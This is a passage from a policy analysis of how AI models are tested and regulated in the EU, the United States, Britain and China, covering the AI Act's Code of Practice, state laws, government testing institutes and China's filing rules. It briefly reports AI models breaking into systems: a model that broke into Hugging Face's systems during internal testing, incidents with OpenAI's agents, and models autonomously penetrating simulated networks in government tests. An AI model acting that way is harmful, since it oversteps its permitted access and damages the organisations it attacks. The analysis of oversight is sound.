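*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) explains that a model falls under Article 55 automatically if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The AI Office can also designate a model below that line. Few models qualify, so the objection about small firms has little force against Article 55. The amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to danger. A model trained with less computing could be good at hacking and still fall outside Article 55 unless the AI Office designated it.

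The details that Article 55 leaves open are in the Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Under the chapter on safety and security, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, a company that has signed must take these steps:

1. Identify the risks. Every company must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
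2. Evaluate the model for each risk with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", including open-ended testing to find behaviour nobody expected.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. Compare the result with its own written criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a safety margin in case the tests failed to bring out everything the model can do.
5. Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and restrict or withdraw it if necessary.
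6. Send the AI Office a report before the model goes on the market, with the reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

A developer would still set its own pass marks, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra on a virology test, but it would have to justify them to a regulator.

The list of four risks also limits what the Code can do about the tests companies have dropped. A company looking for other risks must consider examples that include discrimination and environmental damage, but it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of either kind. The EU's testing duty may therefore not cover the subjects where the evidence that voluntary reporting declines is strongest.

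### What the Code adds on outside evaluators

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model before release, unless the model is comparably safe to one that has already been through the process or the company could not find an evaluator despite reasonable efforts. The company must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internals, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

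The Code's rules for testing after release are more specific. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market and to a version with minimal safeguards, unless the comparable-safety exemption applies. It may not train its models on the evaluators' questions without permission. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding. Without such rules, evaluators have to negotiate each term themselves.

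An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The definition does not mention payment itself, so the AI Office has to decide when a fee makes an evaluator financially dependent.

### What people asked for during drafting

The requirement for outside testing changed as the Code was drafted. The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", by bodies such as the AI Office and outside evaluators, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. According to Soder and Oueslati, who were campaigning for compulsory outside assessment, it had become arguably the most disputed measure in the Code by the third draft, in March 2025, and industry opposition was growing. In its response, by contrast, ACT called the draft Code a valuable step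 and asked for more clarity.

Soder and Oueslati proposed an exemption only for companies that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. The final Code kept the duty but replaced the four-week search with "reasonable efforts" and added the exemption for comparably safe models. This is much closer to what they wanted than a voluntary rule would have been, but it is harder to prove that a company did not make reasonable efforts than that it did not search for four weeks.

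A second consultation, in spring 2026, concerned the Commission's own tests of models. The Future of Life Institute's response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), supported the Commission's broad access to models but called for stricter rules on experts' independence. The institute noted that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Since qualified AI evaluators are scarce, it suggested letting people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028 and tightening the rules afterwards.

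The final European Commission regulation requires experts to declare their interests, a requirement the institute had said was missing from the draft. It still does not automatically exclude an expert who has had recent contracts with AI companies.

Uuk also asked the Commission to publish summaries of its findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists subjects including access, experts, fines and confidentiality, but not publication of results. The public could therefore learn less from a compulsory test by the Commission than from a voluntary one by METR, which publishes its main conclusions even when a company redacts the evidence.

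In July 2026, evaluators commented on a system for scoring their qualifications and independence, which the AI Office presented to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that participants suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. It describes the feedback as positive, with some concerns, but this is the regulator's summary of comments on its own proposal.

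In November the European Commission asked for proposals on embedded evaluations, to discuss at a workshop in January 2027. Its questions include how much access evaluators should get, who should grade them and on what grounds a company may redact their reports. Because the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluation, the AI Office could later expect all companies to follow a practice that began voluntarily. The duty could then grow stricter without a new law, but companies might hesitate to try new kinds of access.

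### What the Commission can enforce

The duties took effect a year before the Commission could punish anyone for breaching them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives a later deadline for older models.

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models began. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained the power to enforce them. |
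| 10 August 2026 | The detailed rules on evaluations and fines came into force. |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply. |

The European Commission can now demand information, test a model itself and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

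On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesperson for the Commission said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

The AI Office's first formal step was milder. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, wrote that the requests of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. He wrote that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it could learn of a skipped test that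 no document mentions.

Staffing may limit how often the EU can check models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. The unit could examine some models closely because few fall under Article 55 of the Act, but METR needed about 27 person-weeks to study a single question at one company.

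### State laws in the United States

California and New York both passed laws on frontier models in 2025. Each relies mainly on a company's own account of its safety work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two laws as they stood in January 2026.

| Question | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company review its safety framework? | Yes, every year | Yes, every year |
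| What must it tell the state about risk? | Confidential summaries, without the underlying test data | The same |
| How soon must it report a serious incident? | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Must it register? | No | Yes |
| Does the law protect whistleblowers? | Yes, for certain employees | No |
| Does anyone independent verify its claims? | No | No |

California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. These frameworks usually state which tests the company will run and what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous level. The law can therefore expose a company that breaks its promises, but the company decides how demanding those promises are.

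Bommasani and colleagues had recommended a "trust but verify" approach for California. They did not endorse a particular bill, but they favoured outside evaluation and legal protection for the evaluators. According to Kwon and Casper, the law protects whistleblowers but provides no independent verification, so the state still has to trust much of what companies report.

Both state laws go further than a duty to test before release, because they explicitly cover models that a company uses internally and require quarterly summaries of that use. This matters because the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was still in an internal test. However, Kwon and Casper found that the laws don't define key words such as "extensively", which help to determine when the duties apply. In the EU, the detailed report on a model is due only when the model goes on the market. For models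 that stay inside the company, the main document the AI Office has is the company's general safety framework.

### References to the AI Act on Hugging Face

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues looked on Hugging Face for signs that developers were responding to the AI Act. They collected about 4.2 million descriptions of the models, datasets and small applications shared there, a million discussions and more than 70 million notes on changes, and searched them for the Act's name and number. Two people independently sorted the matches and agreed 96% of the time. They discarded more than half of the matches, many because "AIA" is also the code for the Arosi language.

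The final sample contained 1,394 descriptions, 41 discussions and 132 notes. About one description in 3,000 mentioned the Act. Roughly 81% of those made a short statement about compliance or responsibility, often that users were responsible for obeying the law. Few explained how the project complied. One developer claimed an exemption based on a computing threshold that comes from non-binding guidelines, not the Act.

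Fifteen of the discussions alleged a violation, but one person had started ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three. The owners of two image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, gave a clearer sign of changed behaviour when they wrote that they had retired both models partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements".

These results fit the prediction that rules produce statements instead of work, but they are weak evidence for it. The search covered only English and would have missed any developer who met a requirement without naming the Act. It ended on 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Most projects on the site are far too small for Article 55 to apply, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether the law makes frontier developers test their models.

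### Changes that companies did not announce

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, studied frontier developers' promises rather than their tests. Zhu collected the safety frameworks of 12 developers and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. For each important change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would know about it.

Eight of the revisions came with the company's account of what had changed. They contained 392 important changes, and readers could not identify 64% of these from the accounts. In about half of those cases, the company mentioned the general subject but not what had changed. If such mentions are counted as disclosure, the undisclosed share falls to 30%. For example, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version replaced this promise with an optional clause on outside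 evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the change in any of the 12 items in its list of changes.

Companies also failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Weakenings made up 75% of the changes to existing commitments, but just under half of all changes when 173 new commitments are included.

California's law requires a company that makes an important change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The silent share was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. But the companies in the two periods are mostly different, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. In Zhu's figures, Anthropic's silent share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Each of these two companies has only one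 revision in each period, so the changes provide little evidence about the law's effect.

Another weakness of the study is that AI models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and their labels often differed from Zhu's on whether a change counted as fully or only partly announced. The results also don't show that anyone broke the law, because a company can justify a revision without listing every change. Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list each important change and its direction. Companies already know what they have rewritten, so this would take them little work, and it would let outsiders notice when a company removes a promised test.

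### Comparing companies before and after a duty

A better study would follow the same companies' testing before and after a duty takes effect. For each major model, researchers would record which risks the company tested for, how many days outside testers had, whether they could use a version without safeguards, and, most usefully, whether any result delayed or changed the release. If duties improve testing, more results should lead to delays or new safeguards. If companies are testing only to comply, they should run more tests and write longer reports while their release decisions stay much the same.

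Reuel and colleagues' scores for social impacts, which run to September 2025, and Staufer and colleagues' scores for 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 already provide part of the baseline. Others could score later reports the same way. The reports that companies send to the AI Office would be more informative, but the Code requires companies to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office could publish totals, such as the median number of days evaluators had, without revealing any company's secrets. It could also ask small developers how much they spend on tests and on paperwork, which would provide figures for the argument about cost.

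It would still be hard to separate the EU law's effect from that of other events. California's law took effect between the start of the EU's duties and the start of enforcement, and the Hugging Face incident and the first promises of embedded evaluation came soon afterwards. Companies may also run the same tests worldwide, which would leave no unaffected group for comparison. The deadline for older models helps with some of these problems. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025, and they have little commercial reason to run new safety tests on those models so late. If they start doing so in the months before the deadline, the EU law is the most likely reason.

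## How ties between governments and firms shape testing in the United States and Britain

Government testing of AI models is voluntary in the United States and Britain. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only legislation could change this for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Testing by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, therefore depends on how well officials and companies get along. In 2026 it also came to depend on relations between the two governments.

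### How voluntary testing works

The company and the government body first agree on what the testers may see and what they must keep secret. Days or weeks before a release, the company gives the testers access to the model, sometimes with the safeguards off. The testers report privately to the company, which decides what to fix and whether to delay the launch. The public may learn about the tests from the company's system card, from a government report, or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its summary was the only public account of the British tests until AISI published its own 25 days later.

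Companies and governments both gain from these ties. The company gets skilled testers who may have secret intelligence about threats, and it can tell customers that a government has examined its model. The government learns what a model can do before criminals start using it, and its staff gain experience they couldn't get from public models alone. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that AISI has drawn top technical people into government even though it pays less than private companies.

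Either side can stop cooperating, but the government has more to lose. The company would lose useful advice but could still release its model without anyone's permission, while the government could test only the public version after the launch. If AISI publishes a result that a company thinks is unfair, the institute might lose early access to the next model, whereas the public would never notice if it withheld the result. AISI has still published awkward results, including its finding that Astra made simulated attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

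### New agreements and fewer public reports

In April 2026 the American centre had a new director for only a few days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 8 November.

The centre gained access to more models in May, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test theirs before release. That month, President Trump called off an executive order on AI safety out of concern that it would inhibit growth. On 2 June he signed an order that led to a voluntary testing framework.

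The centre then stopped publishing reports on what leading models can do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, wrote on 10 June that the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop. That account relied on unnamed people, but the halt itself is well established. Congress began asking about it in August, and it was still in place when the Associated Press wrote in November. In October, Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark through a partnership with the centre, but a company's benchmark does not replace a government's findings about particular models.

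The White House completed the testing framework by its deadline in early August. The tests measure how well a model can attack computer systems, and companies may decline to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The focus on hacking made sense because AI agents had broken into real companies a few weeks earlier, but the tests leave out three of the four risks that the EU's code of practice requires companies to consider.

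On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the AI testing framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued federal agencies over the secrecy. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) described allegations that the framework could be used to hide corruption. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government reached an agreement with the nonprofit that month but later declined to produce key documents.

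The government could keep test questions secret and still publish which models the framework covers, who sees the results and what happens after a bad result. Outsiders cannot check any of this without the framework's text.

### Who tests first

In September American officials also tried to control when Britain could see new models. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations, and not to AISI. On 22 September the company launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

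*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request. An American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and added that the developers were "American companies".

The security argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find them in software that American agencies use, and those agencies would want to repair the flaws before anyone else had the model. But the second tester may not get a turn before the launch. If a company sets aside ten working days for outside tests and American officials use eight, AISI has two. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, so the delay could leave a company without its best-funded government tester.

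The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the interruption lasted 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic's cooperation probably lapsed for longer, because it had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the Politico story appeared.

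### The American centre moves closer to the White House

The next day, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the American centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

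In November two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal and recent. They and the White House official differ on details, but all three describe a centre that increasingly answers to the president's advisers.

Cairncross's office now influences testing in several ways. It asked companies to keep models from AISI, and it wrote the letter refusing Protect Democracy the framework documents. The centre's officials were also to report to two people, one of them the office's director. One office with that much control might coordinate testing well, but it could also keep a bad result from the public.

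Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings in deference to technology companies. Other people told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since a centre with more money might also be less free to publish. The news agency compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers run crash tests, share the data with the public and set national standards. Nobody outside government and the companies can look up the results of the centre's recent tests of AI models.

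Returning the officials to the Commerce Department wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the public reports stopped while the centre was still run from there, although Lutnick had by then invited the two White House officials to help. A law might do more. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, but to protect its findings Congress would also have to specify which results the centre must publish and who may remove material from them.

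### What access AISI has now

The October reversal allowed American companies to share models with AISI but did not oblige them to. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately answered Reuters' questions about it. Better evidence of whether companies were sharing models came on 1 December, when AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about tests on its hardest simulated company network. Both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real attack could be harder.

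AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't do, so OpenAI was almost certainly cooperating. AISI has therefore regained at least some of its special access, though the results do not show whether it received GPT-6.2 Astra before its release or whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its newest models. AISI now needs the consent of each company and, in practice, of the American government.

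### What policy experts feared in 2024

Many worries about the American centre concern regulatory capture, in which public rules or agencies come to serve the industry they oversee. Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and companies helped bring it about. By this definition, a bad policy that officials devise on their own is not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a good one.

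The 17 interviews took place in January and February 2024, and ten were with people in civil society. Interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would not always agree on when a policy harms the public. But in 15 of the interviews, they said that regulation should prevent harm from AI.

Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all. The classic theory of regulatory capture describes the opposite risk, that established companies will seek strict rules to keep out new rivals. Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy against competitors, and one of them thought that legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Interviewees also feared rules that favoured one goal at the expense of others, and good rules that nobody enforced. One recalled how Facebook had let advertisers target housing adverts by race.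 This person said that technology companies had sometimes been able to break existing rules for ten years because enforcement officials did not understand what was happening.

No interviewee suggested that companies were then trying to weaken the agencies themselves, for example by limiting their funding. Most did not think industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had.

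When Wei and colleagues asked how companies exert influence, interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting, or steering what officials worry about and how they measure it. Companies warned that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China, and they promoted their own safety policies as a model for the rules. One interviewee said that companies like to argue about technical details because they have more data than their critics. If a company persuades officials to judge safety by a benchmark on which its model does well, it has done much to convince them that the model is safe before anyone runs a test.

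Advocacy includes lobbying, private meetings and dinners. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. Companies can influence academics by funding their research or lending them computing power that universities can't afford. Companies can also control information, for example by publicising helpful uses of AI while keeping their training data secret.

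Interviewees disagreed about the "revolving door", the movement of staff between government and industry. Some did not see it as a major problem yet. Others expected it to become one after AI laws passed, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s because almost all credible experts had ties to the industry. Companies can also pay for technical posts inside government. This adds useful expertise, but one interviewee thought it also made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely.

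### Comparing the channels with the events of 2026

The table pairs the main channels with what happened in 2026. The numbers come from Wei and colleagues and show in how many of the 17 interviews each channel was identified as important.

| Channel | Interviews | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | The American framework is voluntary and covers only hacking, but no report traces either choice to a company. |
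| Advocacy | 13 | OpenAI asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. |
| Influence on academics | 10 | The reports on government testing contain no example. |
| Control of information | 9 | The government withheld the centre's reports and the framework from the public. |
| Social and intellectual status | 7 | The reports contain no clear example. |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Journalists revealed the publication halt and the request about AISI. |
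| Movement of staff | Opinion divided | The reported move took officials from one part of government to another. |

Agenda-setting fits the events best, because companies opposed to regulation would probably prefer a voluntary framework. But Trump had his own reasons for wanting one, including a long-standing dislike of binding rules. Not all companies have asked for less oversight. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on governments to "pace the frontier". Public statements are an imperfect guide, though, since Wei and colleagues found that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

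OpenAI's request for a stronger centre was advocacy, and it may also have served the company's interest, because a "government-tested" model is easier to sell when the government tester is respected. But the request would count as capture only if the result harmed the public, and it is hard to argue that giving more money to an agency with $10 million a year would do so.

The biggest difference from 2024 is who withheld information. The interviewees described companies that kept facts from the government, whereas in 2026 the government kept its own findings from the public. Companies with poor results may have benefited, but nothing in the reports shows that they asked the government to withhold its findings, so this case does not meet the second condition for capture.

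The centre's lack of money and permanent leadership also looks like a weakness that Wei and colleagues list as a possible outcome of capture, though interviewees hardly discussed it. Here again there is no evidence that companies caused the weakness, and a neglected agency can look very similar to a captured one from outside.

In a more recent, broader study of companies' influence, researchers at four universities examined news articles from around the time of major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. They found that AI companies use techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is good evidence that a company tried to influence a policy, but much weaker evidence that the attempt changed the policy.

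### Pressure from the state on companies

The clearest uses of power in 2026 were by the American government over the companies. In June Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after the government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government cited national security. In October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

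The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when the company sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), although another court had found a parallel measure unconstitutional retaliation.

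Anthropic may have been legally free to refuse the request about AISI, but it had a strong reason to comply because the government had shown only three months earlier that it could interrupt the company's sales. Stan cites Politico's report that Anthropic appeared to have complied. Wei and colleagues include a category for threats by companies against officials, though no interviewee thought companies were using them. They did not study threats by officials against companies, because their subject was industry's influence.

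Pressure from companies on government needs different remedies from pressure by government on companies and testers. Wei and colleagues suggest building expertise in government, funding researchers independently of industry, tightening ethics rules and giving civil society earlier access to policymaking. Those measures would help an agency resist companies, but they would do little for a company that fears its own government or a government tester whose superiors won't let it publish. Legal limits on what officials can demand, and a duty to publish results, would be more useful in those cases.

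A company that needs the government's goodwill may hand over its models quickly and say little about how officials use the results. At the same time, officials who want the company to keep cooperating may not press it to delay a release. The public would then see a smooth partnership but very few findings.

### What closeness makes possible

Supporters of the present arrangement can reply that a tester more distant from the companies would know less. Without companies' cooperation, AISI could not have switched off the safeguards on OpenAI's models or attacked them before criminals could. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of AISI's parent department, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, while companies could still fix them.

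AISI's work with several companies also lets it make comparisons that no single developer could. Its December report compares OpenAI's results with those of earlier models. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat the much harder network, but both Astra models later did. A government preparing its defences needs to know how quickly models across the industry are getting better at such attacks. AISI's results also supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models, which makes the rating more convincing than the company's word alone would.

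These benefits are real but easier to demonstrate for repairs than for release decisions. The number of vulnerabilities found does not show how serious they were or how many the companies fixed. AISI can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but the company still decides whether to release it. A law could give government testers the same technical access without making them depend on the companies' goodwill, though it might make engineers less willing to talk openly with them.

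Cavanaugh and Camilleri would instead make AISI less reliant on early access. Its free testing software, Inspect, already has users in several other national institutes, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard. They also want AISI to help set requirements for firms that test AI for power stations, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and another British body to certify the firms that meet them. AISI could do this work even if a developer refused to share its next model.

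However, the proposal would create a new tie, because AISI would be helping British testing firms win business while helping to decide what counts as good testing. Wei and colleagues warn that an agency with two missions may achieve only one of them, and a government that hopes for a £20 billion testing industry by 2030 might prefer standards its own firms can easily meet.

A smaller step, useful whatever happens to AISI's role, would be for the institute to publish whether it asked for early access to each major model, when it got access, and whether it could switch off the safeguards. Transluce has already promised to disclose which of its requests OpenAI declines. Publishing this would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, and the public could learn that a company or a government had cut off access without waiting for a leak.

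## How the state and firms share the work of testing in China

A Chinese company cannot launch a public chatbot until the government accepts it, but the company does much of the testing. It writes test questions, marks the answers and sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Officials can then question the model themselves and ask for changes. But in the United States and Britain, a company can decline government tests.

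### Filing step by step

Filing is compulsory for services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", but the rules define neither phrase. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that in practice the requirement applies to all AI services open to the public, including chatbots and image generators, even if a foreign company developed them. A model used only inside a company is not a public service, so filing would not cover a case like the Hugging Face incident, which began in an internal test.

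Two procedures run side by side. Algorithm registration began in 2022 for systems that recommend content, such as the next video to watch. A more demanding procedure for large generative models grew up after new rules took effect in August 2023. The best account of how it works comes from Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer, read official documents and Chinese legal commentary, and between April and June 2024 spoke to several Chinese lawyers who guide companies through filing. Together with Pi and colleagues' later analysis of the rules, the article suggests the following sequence:

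1. The company registers its algorithm online, giving details of the business and the product and its own assessment of the risks. Officials mainly check that the paperwork is in order.
2. For a public generative service, the company prepares a larger file. This includes a safety self-assessment, the service agreement, the rules for staff who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
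3. The company gives the CAC's provincial office test accounts, so that testers can question the model before its launch.
4. If the CAC is not satisfied with the answers, the company trains the model further and the testers try again. This can take several rounds.
5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, it issues a number and adds the service to a public list.
6. The company must report any change to the filed information within ten working days.

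Some of the lawyers thought that provincial offices tested models themselves, while others thought these offices only passed documents to the central office. Some said the CAC had hired outside agencies to do the testing, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. The lawyers also disagreed about whether the company or the regulator starts the second procedure.

A company that skips filing may have to withdraw its service or pay a fine, and in extreme cases the people responsible can face criminal charges. Some app stores will not list a new app without a registration number. But one lawyer said a company cannot really fail. If the CAC is dissatisfied, the company adjusts its model and tries again, and it may have to repeat this for a long time.

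Outsiders can't tell how often that happens, because the government publishes only successful filings. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024. In May of that year, the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45% had filed successfully. Research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. That leaves at least 100 or so unregistered models from other developers. The CAC may have sent some of these back for changes, while other developers may have been waiting or never have applied.

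The public lists also omit the test results. They give the company's name and the product's name, main purpose and number, in Word documents that readers have to download and compile themselves. A user can check that the government accepted a chatbot, but not how the chatbot performed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra left out important details, but it included far more information than any entry on the Chinese lists.

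### What a 90% pass means

The pass marks are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, and its test methods are in an appendix marked "for reference", but Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark large models have to meet in practice.

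| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked once by people and once by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% safe |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
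| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

An answer is safe if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include pornography and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. Nine are kinds of discrimination, such as by gender or ethnicity. The others cover harm to other people's rights, commercial wrongs such as breach of copyright, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

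Suppose a company has the smallest question bank the standard allows, which is 2,000 questions. At least 50 must cover each political or discrimination risk, and at least 20 must cover each of the other risks. The company draws 1,000 questions at random, and the model passes if at least 900 answers are safe. A risk with 50 questions in the bank will contribute about 25 to the sample. If the model answers all 25 unsafely and everything else safely, it scores 97.5%. It could answer every question on four such risks unsafely and still pass with 90%.

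The pass mark is an average, so a model could fail completely on one subject without the company's score showing it. Officials might well notice such a failure when they question the model themselves. But the 90% applies to the model's answers before any filtering, and users should see fewer unsafe answers because the service must also screen what they type.

One refusal test uses questions the model should refuse, and the other uses questions it should answer. With 300 questions in each test, the model must refuse at least 285 of the first set and at most 15 of the second. A chatbot that declined every question would therefore fail the second test. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't meet the standard by training its model to avoid these subjects.

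A company can also prepare for the test in ways that make the result less informative. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If the company uses the same questions for its assessment, a high score means little. The standard reduces this problem by requiring the company to update the assessment questions at least once a month, but the company also writes the new questions.

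The subjects tested differ sharply from those in Western practice. Discrimination, which developers' release reports cover less than they used to, accounts for almost a third of the listed risks. The list does not specifically mention help with biological weapons or a model escaping human control. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, and they recommend that regulators also require tests for catastrophic risks. A separate government framework does discuss weapons and loss of control, but it isn't binding.

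It is also uncertain how closely companies follow the standard. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, doubts that companies rushing to release new models will follow all its requirements. It adds that the body that writes the standards has become less open and often delays publication.

### Registration or licensing

Experts disagree about whether filing is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar quoted in Bit Wise, wrote that, according to lawyers, many companies now only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, thought regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

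The two procedures may explain much of this disagreement. Algorithm registration is largely a formality, and the 2022 rules let companies complete it up to ten working days after a service starts. The procedure for large models involves direct testing before launch, and the CAC can keep a chatbot offline indefinitely. For a public chatbot, filing therefore works much like a licence. Pi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the documents and call the system "pre-market approval".

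The process is an unusually informal kind of licence. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the in-person consultations and repeated testing. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." This informality lets officials change their demands as models change, but it leaves a company with little to rely on if it thinks a demand is unreasonable. The lawyers said that experiences might differ between companies and that the process could change within three months.

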